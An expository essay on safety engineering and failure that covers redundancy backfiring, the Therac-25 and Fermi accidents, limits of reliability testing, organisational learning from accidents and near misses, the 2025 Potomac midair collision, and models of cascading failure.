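Sagan, who had earlier studied close calls with nuclear weapons, turned to nuclear site security after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) warned that adding guards could make these sites less secure. It described three ways redundancy can backfire: safeguards can fail together, people can shirk duties they expect others to cover, and added protection can encourage people to use a system in riskier ways.

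An extra part can bring down the parts it was supposed to back up. Downer imagines an aeroplane that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a probability $p$ of failing during a flight, and a fraction $c$ of failures are explosions that destroy the aircraft. With $n$ engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

$$1-(1-pc)^n+\big(p(1-c)\big)^n.$$

The last term covers flights on which every engine fails without exploding. If $p$ and $c$ are both one in ten, the risk is 10 percent with one engine, 2.8 percent with two, 3.0 percent with three and 3.9 percent with four. Boeing used real figures to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with four.

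People who know they have a backup may also take less care. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that they missed the problem partly because there were so many of them, though nobody knows what a smaller group would have found.

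People may offset the added safety by taking more risks. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan on childproof aspirin bottles, which he says led to more poisonings because parents stopped putting the bottles away. In his similar explanation of the Challenger launch, Thiokol's managers withdrew their objection to launching after a NASA official reminded them that the joint had a second O-ring, but the cold had affected both rings.

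It is a separate question how often such effects outweigh the benefit of a backup. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) replied that Sagan had assumed how strong they were. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's remaining effectiveness by 15 percent, the force as a whole reaches about 92 percent with five guards and then declines slowly. Bunn adds that guards may be more willing to fight if they expect to win, and that mock attacks could supply real data. A simulation by Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but it started from those hypotheses and could not measure how strong the effects are at real sites.

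### Fermi and the Therac-25

The partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966 began with a safeguard against meltdowns. Late in the design, someone worried that molten fuel could collect at the bottom of the vessel and restart the chain reaction. *Nuclear Plant Accidents* (Lochbaum, 2016) describes how the designers added sloping metal guides to spread the fuel out, and covered the guides with six thin zirconium sheets to protect them from the heat. Two of the sheets came loose. The liquid sodium that cooled the reactor carried loose metal up against the underside of the core, where it obstructed the flow, and two fuel elements partly melted.

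Workers removed one bent sheet in March 1968 and found the other that November. In *Compilation of Current Technical Experience at Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant*, Costello (1969) judged that the second sheet was more likely to be the cause because it was flatter.

Warnings had appeared for months. In August 1966 the sodium leaving some fuel elements was 40 to 47 percent hotter than the sodium leaving others, and the staff wondered whether the temperature sensors were faulty. They moved the suspect elements to check, restarted the reactor in October and kept raising the power until radiation alarms went off.

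The sheets did not duplicate anything, so no calculation about independent backups would have exposed the danger. Lochbaum thinks a design reviewer would have found it just by asking what would happen if a sheet came loose. The reactor restarted years later without the sheets. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*, engineers had concluded that the accident the sheets were meant to protect against could not happen.

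The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, relied on its operator to confirm each action. It often halted with an obscure error message, and the operator pressed P to proceed. The messages rarely meant anything, so operators got used to pressing P dozens or hundreds of times a day, as the engineer Mikey Dickerson recounts in Military Times. The machine gave six patients overdoses, and three of them died. One operator restarted it several times without knowing that each restart delivered another overdose.

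Confirmation had become a habit, but even an attentive operator would have been a poor safeguard, because her information about the beam came mainly from the computer that had malfunctioned. In an investigation published in 1993, Leveson and Clark Turner found one of the same software errors in an older machine, the Therac-20. The error injured nobody there because separate hardware interlocks prevented the overdose.

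### Keeping the backup or removing the hazard

The Therac-20 is a good argument for redundancy because its designers did not have to know about the software error for the interlocks to work. Downer notes that even critics of redundancy calculations rarely object to backups themselves. They have good reason, since backups made the pumps and the missile programs much safer or more reliable despite being far from independent.

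Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, thought designers should first try to remove the hazard, an approach he called inherently safer design and summed up as "what you don't have, can't leak". From the 1970s he urged designers to keep less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant so that people have fewer chances to make mistakes.

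The chemical that escaped at Bhopal was an intermediate product, which the plant stored for convenience. Several of the safeguards around the tank were out of service that night, and an additional one might have been too. If the plant had not stored the chemical, the tank could not have leaked it, whatever else went wrong.

Designers cannot remove every hazard. A plant that stores smaller amounts of hazardous material may need more deliveries, which moves some of the danger onto the road. A nuclear reactor needs fuel that stays hot after shutdown. Designers still need barriers against the hazards that remain, and the common-cause arithmetic suggests spending money on making those barriers different from each other before adding more of the same kind.

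### How little a clean test proves

Someone must also show that the finished system is safe enough. Downer writes that in the United States, every safety-critical element of an airliner must not fail more than once in a billion hours of use.

Suppose a system runs for $n$ hours without failing. If failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of such a run is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The chance falls to 5 percent when

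$$\lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this value the 95 percent upper bound, because a system with a higher failure rate would be unlikely to pass the test. After 100,000 hours, or more than eleven years, the bound is 3 failures in 100,000 hours. The target of one failure in a billion hours is 30,000 times stricter, and supporting it would require a test of three billion hours, or about 340,000 years.

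Testing many copies at once still takes too long. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on each ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running, engineers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Extrapolating from the bugs that programmers have already fixed doesn't help much either. One program in an earlier experiment at first failed on 98 percent of inputs, and five repairs brought its failure rate below one in 1,000. Butler and Finelli calculated that if the trend continued, the program would need about 17 repairs to reach one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last of those bugs would take 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than normal use.

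How much redundancy reduces the risk of failure depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Suppose three programs each fail once in a million runs, and the computer runs them every second and follows the majority. If they fail independently, the system fails about once in 93 million hours. Butler and Finelli show that if they don't, the chance of failure in any one hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. To establish independence at this level, engineers would have to measure how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

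Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached the same conclusion in 1993. They reasoned that someone who starts with no opinion about a system and watches it run for $n$ hours without failing should give it only about even odds of surviving another $n$ hours.

### Forecasts and records

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated Challenger, collected estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on any one flight. They ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from managers. He pointed out that, at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

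NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two Shuttles, or about one in 68 flights. If the risk per flight had been 1 in 100, the chance of losing at least two would have been 39 percent. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

This discredits the managers' figure but is weak evidence against risk assessment, because the figure did not come from a serious assessment. A range safety officer had counted earlier rocket flights and found that about 1 in 25 had failed. NASA officials answered that the Shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

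The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 is a fairer test of the method. It estimated one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. Power reactors around the world have now run for a total of roughly 20,000 years, so if the estimate applied to all of them, one melted core would be the expected number. How badly it did depends on what one counts:

| What counts | Number | Chance of at least that many if the estimate were right |
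|---|---|---|
| Melted cores: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three at Fukushima | 5 | 0.4 percent |
| Accidents, with Fukushima as one | 3 | 8 percent |
| US accidents only, in about 5,000 reactor-years | 1 | 22 percent |

People who distrust the estimate count every core that melted, and some add early reactors such as Fermi. Its defenders reply that the study analysed two American plants, neither of which resembled Chernobyl, and that one tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. They also argue that plants have improved since the earlier accidents. These are reasonable points, but people who decide what counts after seeing the results can usually find a reason to leave out an awkward case. Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three also matters less to people living nearby, who face the radiation from every core that melts.

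Based on the two worldwide counts, the study underestimated the risk by a factor of three to five. That is a serious error for anyone deciding whether to build 1,000 reactors, but within the study's own tolerance of a factor of ten. The Shuttle managers' error was much larger, a factor of about 1,500.

### Which numbers to rely on

Risk estimates are most trustworthy where failures are common enough to count. For example, if an emergency diesel generator starts 59 times in a row, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that it starts at least 95 percent of the time. They can also use these estimates to rank repairs, as in the toxic tank example.

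A very small figure for the whole system deserves much less trust, because the chance of a mistake in the analysis may be far larger than the figure itself. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made this argument in 2010. Suppose an analyst calculates one failure in a billion hours, but there is one chance in 1,000 that she has overlooked something that makes the true rate one in 100,000. The rate to plan for is then

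$$0.999 \times 10^{-9} + 0.001 \times 10^{-5} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{-8},$$

which is eleven times her answer. Refining the original calculation would hardly change this, since nearly all of the risk comes from what she may have overlooked.

A very small calculated risk is most dangerous when people treat it as a reason not to prepare. The aviation industry considered it impossible for a DC-10 to lose all three of its hydraulic systems, so crews weren't trained for it. In July 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 exploded, and the debris cut all three. The pilots had to work out during the flight how to steer by adjusting the power of the two remaining engines, and they saved some of the people on board.

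## Do organisations learn from accidents and near misses?

Dennis Fitch, an instructor travelling as a passenger on that DC-10, came to the cockpit to work the throttles. He knew that a Japanese Boeing 747 had lost all its hydraulic systems in 1985 and crashed, killing 520 people, and he had used a simulator to practise steering on engine power alone. The industry had not made such practice part of pilots' training.

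Researchers have tried to measure how often whole organisations learn the way Fitch did. Their results conflict, partly because data can easily appear to show learning when none took place.

### Learning from failed rocket launches

Space launches suit this research because their failures are obvious and common enough to analyse statistically. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, compared what organisations learned from their failures and from their successes. According to *Making the Most of Failure*, a summary of the paper in strategy+business, they studied more than 4,600 launches, including 426 failures, in nine countries between 1957 and 2004. They used a regression to estimate how an organisation's record affected the chance that its next launch would fail.

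Madsen and Desai found that organisations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later than those that had not. They estimated that organisations kept 89 percent of what they learned from a failure after one year, but only 34 percent of what they learned from a success. If organisations lost the same shares every year, after three years they would keep 70 percent of what they learned from a failure and 4 percent of what they learned from a success.

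The space shuttle shows why success might teach so little. In 2002 Atlantis lost a piece of foam during launch and returned safely, and NASA hardly investigated. A few months later foam destroyed Columbia, and investigators went through 30,000 documents and recommended 29 changes. (The launch study is not a fair test of Safety-II, Hollnagel's proposal to study what goes right, because few launch organisations examined their successes in the way he recommends.)

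Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, found a serious flaw in the usual statistical method, and they list the launch study among those that use it. The flaw shows up with hypothetical rockets that fail at random, once in 100 launches on average, and never improve. If their launches are grouped by the number of earlier failures, each group is a run of successes that ends with one failure, because that failure starts the next group. The failure therefore always comes when the count of past successes is at its highest for the group. A regression that includes the counts of past successes and past failures will tend to make it look as if successes make failure more likely and failures make it less likely.

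Bennett and Snyder generated 1,000 sets of random data like this, and the method found statistically significant "learning" in most of them. They then applied it to about 112,000 liver transplants in the United States. It suggested that hospitals learned from patients' deaths, but it suggested an even larger effect when the deaths were random. A sounder method, based only on whether the previous patient had died within a day, found no learning. After such a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was about 70 percent higher, although the estimate was very uncertain.

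Madsen and Desai may still be right. Bennett and Snyder say that other variables in a study can reduce the flaw, and a lost rocket usually leads to a much longer investigation than the death of a very sick patient. But the figures of 89 and 34 percent deserve little weight until someone repeats the analysis with a better method.

### Varied causes and airline accidents

Airlines also differ in what kind of trouble they have had. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked whether varied causes teach an airline more than similar ones. They studied 310 US airlines, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between 1983 and 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories. If $p_i$ is the share of causes in category $i$, their measure of variety is

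$$H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i.$$

Two mechanical faults and a pilot error give 0.64. A mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error give 1.10.

Airlines whose accidents and incidents had more varied causes over the previous three years had fewer accidents and incidents afterwards. An increase of one standard deviation in variety was associated with 1.66 fewer events per 100,000 departures, compared with an average of 4.07. The reduction associated with variety within single events was smaller, at 0.88.

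Haunschild and Sullivan think that managers look for deeper causes when accidents vary in their immediate causes. An executive told them about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, and both engines lost their oil in flight. The airline could have just blamed the pilot and the mechanics. But because the accidents were so different, its managers looked for a connection and found that everyone had been hurrying to leave on time.

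The flaw that Bennett and Snyder found matters less here because the main result concerns the variety of causes, not the number of past failures, and Haunschild and Sullivan counted only the previous three years. But their study has other weaknesses. The number and variety of an airline's events were so closely correlated (0.82) that their effects are hard to separate, even with statistical controls. The study took its causes from official reports, so an airline's measured variety may partly reflect how thoroughly investigators looked.

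The benefit also did not extend to the 12 largest airlines. Their rates fell as the whole industry gained experience, possibly because they learned from other airlines or because aircraft and regulation improved.

### Why near misses can make people bolder

Accidents are rare, so organisations would learn much faster if they could also learn from near misses. But psychologists have found that people often draw the wrong lesson from a near miss.

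In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. The manager made similar decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and was saved only by luck in the third. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but gave a different rating to the manager whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, even though they did not necessarily think failure had become less likely.

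Whether this is a mistake depends on what the near miss reveals. Suppose a fault appears on a fraction $h$ of flights and destroys the aircraft in a fraction $c$ of those. The risk per flight is then $hc$. An engineer knows that $c$ is 10 percent but thinks $h$ is equally likely to be 1 or 20 percent, so she puts the risk at about 1 percent. If the fault appears on the first flight and does no damage, $h$ is probably 20 percent, and she should almost double her estimate, to 1.9 percent, even though the flight ended safely. If she had instead known $h$ and been unsure about $c$, the same flight should have lowered her estimate a little.

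Newswise describes a study in which both specialists in risk and natural disasters and members of the public bought less insurance after a near miss and were less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

However, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that the way a near miss is described affects how people respond to it. They took more risks when they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The participants were making choices about imaginary storms and missions, so the study shows that the bias exists but not how much it affects an organisation with engineers and written procedures.

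### Hindsight and the single cause

After an accident people often make the opposite mistake, the hindsight bias that Cook warned investigators about. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in 1975 by giving people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asking how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34 percent chance, while those he had told that the British won gave it 57 percent. Telling others that the Gurkhas had won raised the estimate for a Gurkha victory from 21 to 38 percent. The effect remained even when he asked people to answer as if they did not know the result.

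The severity of an outcome also biases professional judgment. In a 1991 study by Robert Caplan and colleagues, 112 anaesthetists reviewed cases that were identical except that the patient's injury was either temporary or permanent. The share who rated the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

An investigator who knows the outcome can therefore easily find somebody who should have seen it coming. If the investigator wants a single root cause, that person's mistake is the obvious candidate. Bennett and Snyder quote the management researcher Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of the failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy. They usually said 2 to 5 percent, but admitted that their organisations treated 70 to 90 percent as blameworthy. Employees who expect to be blamed have a good reason not to report failures.

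### The National Transportation Safety Board

Aviation has two institutions meant to counter these problems. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States. Its chair describes it as an independent federal agency that establishes the facts and the "cause or probable cause" (Homendy, 2026, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*).

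The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates airlines, directs air traffic and designs routes, so if it investigated accidents it would often have to judge its own decisions. Congress set up the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 and separated it completely from the Department of Transportation in 1975. The board can criticise the FAA freely, but it can only recommend changes. Lawyers cannot use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which makes it a little easier for investigators to look for causes without deciding who should pay.

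Independence protects investigators from pressure, but hindsight can still bias them because they always know how the flight ended. The phrase "probable cause" also suggests a single cause, although the board often names several.

### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

The second institution collects reports of near misses and other problems before anyone is hurt. On 1 December 1974 a TWA Boeing 727 approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what the controller's clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. (Engineers failed to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse in much the same way three years later.)

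The FAA set up a national reporting scheme in response, and in 1976 handed the work to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The scheme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System, accepts reports from pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. NASA's analysts remove names and other identifying details, send the part of the form that shows who wrote it back to that person, and warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards.

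Two rules protect people who report. The FAA may not use a report to punish its author unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will normally waive the penalty for someone who reported the violation to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate and the person has had a clean record for the previous five years. A pilot who has strayed off course therefore gains by reporting the mistake.

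The best evidence that such protection works comes from Denmark, which made reports by air traffic controllers confidential and free from punishment in 2001. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg, of the Danish air traffic service, wrote in 2003 that controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. Flying in Denmark is very unlikely to have become 65 times more dangerous in a year, so nearly all of the increase must have come from controllers becoming more willing to report.

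It is much harder to show that reports prevent accidents. NASA's system cannot measure how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report. Accidents have become rarer since it began, but engines, training and navigation have improved too. In AIN's *NTSB Stresses Importance of Collaboration and Data Use To Boost Safety* (2026), the NTSB official Warren Randolph partly credits information sharing for the lower rate of fatal accidents in general aviation. He also says, with better support, that organisations would not have shared data without protection from enforcement.

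### The collision over the Potomac

On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army Black Hawk helicopter collided over the Potomac River, near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The accident is an unusually good test of reporting because the authorities had already received many warnings.

FlightGlobal reported in March 2025 that the NTSB had found 15,214 "close-proximity events" between airliners and helicopters near the airport from October 2021 to December 2024, or about 13 a day. In these events, the aircraft were less than a nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet apart vertically. In 85 of them, about one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

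Many of the 15,214 were probably not near misses, because controllers often let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight, which allows aircraft to pass close together legally. The 85 are harder to explain this way. The route's design was also a problem. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at its permitted height of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a jet approaching one of the runways.

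The data came from a voluntary safety reporting system, and Homendy said the FAA could have used it at any time. The NTSB completed its investigation in January 2026 and gave several reasons why nobody acted:

- The FAA looked at near-collisions one at a time, according to Gizmodo. Each one had ended safely, so none was much of a reason to move a route.
- The FAA was supposed to review its helicopter routes every year, but the NTSB found no evidence that it had.
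- Local controllers and other helicopter operators had raised concerns about the places where traffic conflicted. In NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, the board says that the FAA did not act on their recommendations.
- The Army did not monitor flight data from its helicopters near major airports and took little part in safety reporting. It therefore did not notice that its crews routinely flew above the permitted height.

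The NTSB's statement of probable cause also blames the air traffic system for keeping traffic moving by relying too much on pilots to see one another. The pattern fits both near-miss bias and the normalisation of deviance, but the NTSB's findings are about how the FAA handled data, and nobody measured how safe its managers felt.

Fischhoff's results are a reason to be careful with the figure of 15,214. The NTSB counted those events after the collision, when it knew what to count. The FAA had to watch for many other dangers at hundreds of airports. But the complaints from controllers and the requirement for annual reviews both predated the collision, so the case against the FAA does not depend on hindsight.

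### What changed after the crash

The FAA restricted helicopters near the airport, cut the limit on arrivals from 36 to 26 an hour and later raised it to 30, according to UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington*. In May 2026 it said that controllers near congested airports no longer relied on pilots' eyesight to separate helicopters from airliners.

The FAA also reacted very differently to the next near miss. In May 2025 a Black Hawk came too close to the airport, and two airliners had to abandon their landings. The FAA suspended Army training flights there that month, which it had not done after 85 closer encounters before the crash. Tinsley and her colleagues' distinction explains this well, since four months after 67 deaths people saw the event as a disaster that almost happened.

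The FAA has been slower to make changes that cost more. The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA, and in September 2026 it graded 11 of the FAA's 33 responses "unacceptable" (Ryan, 2026, *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses 'Unacceptable'*). The main dispute is over ADS-B In, equipment that receives the positions other aircraft broadcast and warns the crew about nearby traffic. Simulations suggested that it could have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA had not said whether it would require the equipment.

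The grades measure how satisfied the NTSB is with the FAA's answers, not how much risk remains. But an outside review supports the board. In November 2026, the National Academies concluded in *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed* that the FAA and the Army had not adequately dealt with long-standing weaknesses before the collision, and that some of the hazards remained. Ryan (2026) adds in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* that the FAA did not consistently use the safety information it had or check whether its fixes worked.

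That same month CBS News' *Army wants to resume training flights* reported that the Army planned to resume flying near the airport, possibly as early as 1 December, although the FAA had not yet received a formal request. Congressional leaders had agreed in principle to require traffic displays with alerts.

### When reports lead to action

Protecting people who report leads to more reports, as Denmark shows. Having many reports did not help at Reagan National, where the FAA had thousands of records but no one combined them into an estimate of the risk. The controllers there saw the pattern but could not change the helicopter route. A reporting system changes behaviour only if someone has the job of looking for patterns across reports and can either act on them or reach someone who can.

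People who judge each near miss as it comes tend to be reassured by its safe ending, so an organisation should also decide in advance how many serious events will force a review. The 85 serious encounters averaged six or seven every three months. If the FAA had set the limit at three in any three months, it would almost certainly have had to review the route by the spring of 2022, nearly three years before the collision. That limit is easy to choose in hindsight, and the FAA would have needed figures from other airports to know whether three was unusual.

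Someone also has to keep counting incidents after a change. If serious encounters fall from six or seven a quarter to none, the fix has probably worked. A fall in voluntary reports is much weaker evidence, because people may have stopped filing them.

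## Is there a general science of failure?

Managers at Babcock & Wilcox, NASA and the Federal Aviation Administration all had warnings but did not act on them in time. Parallels like this have encouraged people to look for laws of failure that hold in any complex system.

A science of failure would need measurable terms, so that two analysts who examine the same plant reach roughly the same result. It would also need predictions that are made before the event and could prove wrong, and known limits on where its laws hold. The reliability formula $e^{-\lambda t}$ meets all these requirements on a small scale. Anyone can count failures to find $\lambda$ and then forecast how many of 1,000 pumps will fail next year, and the formula is known to stop working once the pumps begin to wear out.

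General maxims, cross-industry frameworks and the mathematics of cascades are all candidates for a general science of failure, but none of them is one yet. The mathematics comes closest, though it applies mainly to power lines.

### Gall's laws

John Gall, a paediatrician in Michigan, published *General Systemantics* in 1975 after 30 publishers had turned it down. It offers dozens of laws about why systems of all kinds, including governments, railways and post offices, go wrong. The book is partly a joke, but *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) recommends it alongside Cook's essay.

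Some of Gall's laws fit any outcome. One is that when a fail-safe system fails, it fails by failing to fail safe, which is true by definition. Another is that a malfunction may go undetected for a long time, perhaps forever. No inspection could refute that, because an undetected malfunction would also produce a clean inspection. Gall also writes that systems generally work poorly or not at all, and that some complex systems work, so the two claims together fit any system, however well it works.

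Other laws are testable. Gall claims that larger systems are more likely to fail unexpectedly, and that loose systems last longer and work better, which resembles Perrow's view of tight coupling. Researchers could check both claims once they had agreed how to measure size and looseness. Gall also says that nobody can ordinarily predict how a complex system will fail from its structure. The Reactor Safety Study is partial evidence against this, because its analysts found the dangerous pair of valves at Surry by studying the plant's design. (The word "ordinarily" gives Gall some room.)

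Gall's best-known law is that every complex system that works evolved from a simple system that worked, and that a complex system designed from scratch never works. This is a bolder claim because it rules something out, but people can argue about what "from scratch" means. The space shuttle carried a crew on its first orbital flight and landed safely, although nobody had put a smaller version into orbit first. A defender of Gall could say that the shuttle evolved from earlier rockets and rocket planes, or that it never really worked, since two shuttles were lost in 135 missions.

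To prevent such escapes, researchers would have to classify projects and define success at the start, then wait for the outcomes. They might well find that projects with a working predecessor succeed more often. That would be useful, but much weaker than Gall's claim.

### The York framework

In 2019, Engineering X, a collaboration founded by the Royal Academy of Engineering and Lloyd's Register Foundation, asked a team at the University of York for a common way to discuss safety across industries. The resulting report, *Safer Complex Systems* (McDermid, Burton and colleagues, 2021), presents a framework of six elements. Causes of complexity have consequences that can lead to systemic failures, meaning failures of the whole system rather than of one part. Controls during design and controls during operation make such failures less likely, while exacerbating factors make them more likely.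 Each element has entries at three levels: governance, management, and tasks and technology.

One of their cases is an outbreak of E. coli in Germany. Standards had fallen behind, a consequence of complexity, and this led to a systemic failure, inadequate regulatory control. Infected beansprouts reached the food supply even though they had been through the required tests. Another case is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose pilots found it extremely difficult to override an automatic control system. McDermid and colleagues suggest calling this an "authority mismatch", one of the eight kinds of systemic failure they list. They know of no earlier attempt to classify such failures.

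Different people might not classify the same failure in the same way. In a worked example about shortages of protective equipment during the COVID-19 pandemic, the York team list scientific uncertainty about how the virus spread as a cause, but add that it could also be an exacerbating factor. An easy test would be to give two teams the same 40 accident reports and ask them to choose which of eight kinds of systemic failure was the main one in each. Teams choosing at random would agree on about five reports, so they would need to agree on far more than five to show that the classification is consistent.

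The 2021 framework does not make predictions. McDermid and colleagues describe it as "descriptive" and leave the prediction of operational risk to a later, "analytical" stage. To predict risk, they would need to link particular causes to particular failures, and they left most of those links out to keep the framework easy to understand. The framework allows any cause to precede any failure, so no accident could contradict it. In September 2020, 131 people from 20 countries tried it in two online workshops and found it broadly helpful. This is decent evidence that it helps people from different industries talk to each other, which was its main purpose.

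The York team's definition of complexity causes a further difficulty. They follow complexity theory in calling a system complex if nobody can predict some of its behaviour from its parts and their interactions. Taken strictly, this means that an analyst who predicted a failure that way would have shown that the system was not complex. In practice the team are less strict. They think a simulation with pilots could have exposed the problem with the 737 MAX, but that would have required a detailed model of one particular aircraft.

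*Beyond the limits of knowledge*, a later report in the same programme by Judge, Elahi and colleagues, has similar limits. It describes three types of failure at the boundaries of systems. The people running a "myopic" system ignore its surroundings, as the owners of Fukushima ignored the danger of tsunamis. An "accidental" system has changed since it was designed. In a "disjointed" system, information does not get from one part to another. The report says that a failure can belong to several types and that more types may emerge, so it is hard to imagine a failure that would not fit.

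### How a cascade grows

Mathematical models of cascades are much easier to prove wrong. The simplest is the branching model, which researchers have also used to study family trees, cosmic rays and epidemics. Suppose each failure causes $r$ further failures on average. One failure then leads to $r$ failures in the next step, $r^2$ in the step after that, and so on. If $r$ is below 1, the expected total is

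$$1+r+r^2+r^3+\dots=\frac{1}{1-r}.$$

When $r$ is 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the totals are 2, 10 and 100. If $r$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and a cascade can continue until every part of the system has failed.

The danger is hard to see from everyday experience. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, the first failure causes no others with probability $e^{-r}$. This probability is 41 percent when $r$ is 0.9 and 37 percent when $r$ is 0.99. An operator would hardly notice the difference, even though the average cascade is ten times as large at the higher value.

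### Sudden collapse and hidden fragility

In 2010 Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues modelled two networks that depend on each other, such as a power grid and the communications network that controls it and runs on its electricity. Each node in one network depends on a node in the other. A node fails if its partner fails or if it gets cut off from the largest surviving part of its own network, so damage can pass back and forth between the two networks.

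Take two very large random networks in which each node has four links on average. If a fraction $p$ of the nodes survive the initial damage, the fraction $S$ still working at the end satisfies

$$S=p\left(1-e^{-4S}\right)^2.$$

If the initial damage destroys 38 percent of the nodes, about 37 percent of the original nodes still work when the cascade ends. If it destroys 39 percent, practically none do. A single network with the same number of links would still have 54 percent of its nodes working after losing 39 percent.

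The model assumes that nodes have no backup, such as a battery, and that every failure can travel in both directions. Real infrastructure may not behave like that. In August 2019 a lightning strike in England led to a power cut that affected more than a million users and disrupted railways, hospitals, water supplies and airports. Judge and colleagues describe the disruption as spreading outwards from the grid. The collapse that Buldyrev and colleagues describe would also have required failures in those other systems to spread back to the grid.

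Around the same time as the first models of blackouts, the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle argued that large failures can also arise because designers who protect a system efficiently against expected shocks leave it fragile to others. They called this "highly optimised tolerance".

In a hypothetical forest, sparks land 100 times as often in the dry half as in the wet half. A forester has 11 kilometres of firebreak to divide between them, and the area a fire burns, in hectares, is 10 divided by the kilometres of firebreak in that half. The average loss is lowest with 10 kilometres in the dry half and one in the wet half. Fires then burn 1.1 hectares on average, compared with 1.8 if the forester divides the firebreak equally. But if the weather changes and the two halves swap spark rates, the average fire burns 9.9 hectares with the 10-to-1 split and still 1.8 with the equal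 split.

### Ten years of power line failures

Power grids are a good place to test these ideas because utilities record every line that fails, including the many failures that leave nobody without electricity. In *Number and propagation of line outages in cascading events in electric power transmission systems*, Dobson and Carreras (2010) analysed 8,864 line outages that a North American utility recorded over ten years. They counted an outage as the start of a new cascade if it came more than an hour after the previous one, and as the start of a new step in the same cascade if the gap was between a minute and an hour. This gave 5,227 cascades, in which each outage led to 0.29 others on average.

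Putting 0.29 into the formula gives 1.4 outages for each initial one, which is correct. But it has to be, because the 0.29 came from the same totals. The later steps are a real test of whether $r$ is constant:

| Step | Outages recorded | Outages per outage in the previous step | Outages expected if $r$ were constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6,254 | | 6,254 |
| 1 | 1,143 | 0.18 | 1,840 |
| 2 | 434 | 0.38 | 540 |
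| 3 | 227 | 0.52 | 160 |
| 4 | 155 | 0.68 | 47 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The simple model fails this test badly, predicting only about a thousandth as many outages at step 10 as occurred. The figure of 0.97 comes from only a few outages, and Dobson and Carreras judge that $r$ levels off at about 0.75.

When they let $r$ rise from 0.18 to 0.75, the model closely matched the distribution of cascade sizes. But they had estimated $r$ from the same records, so the match didn't show that the model could predict future cascades. The model also gives only the number of failures, not which lines fail. If five lines fail at once, their figures imply that about seven will have failed by the end.

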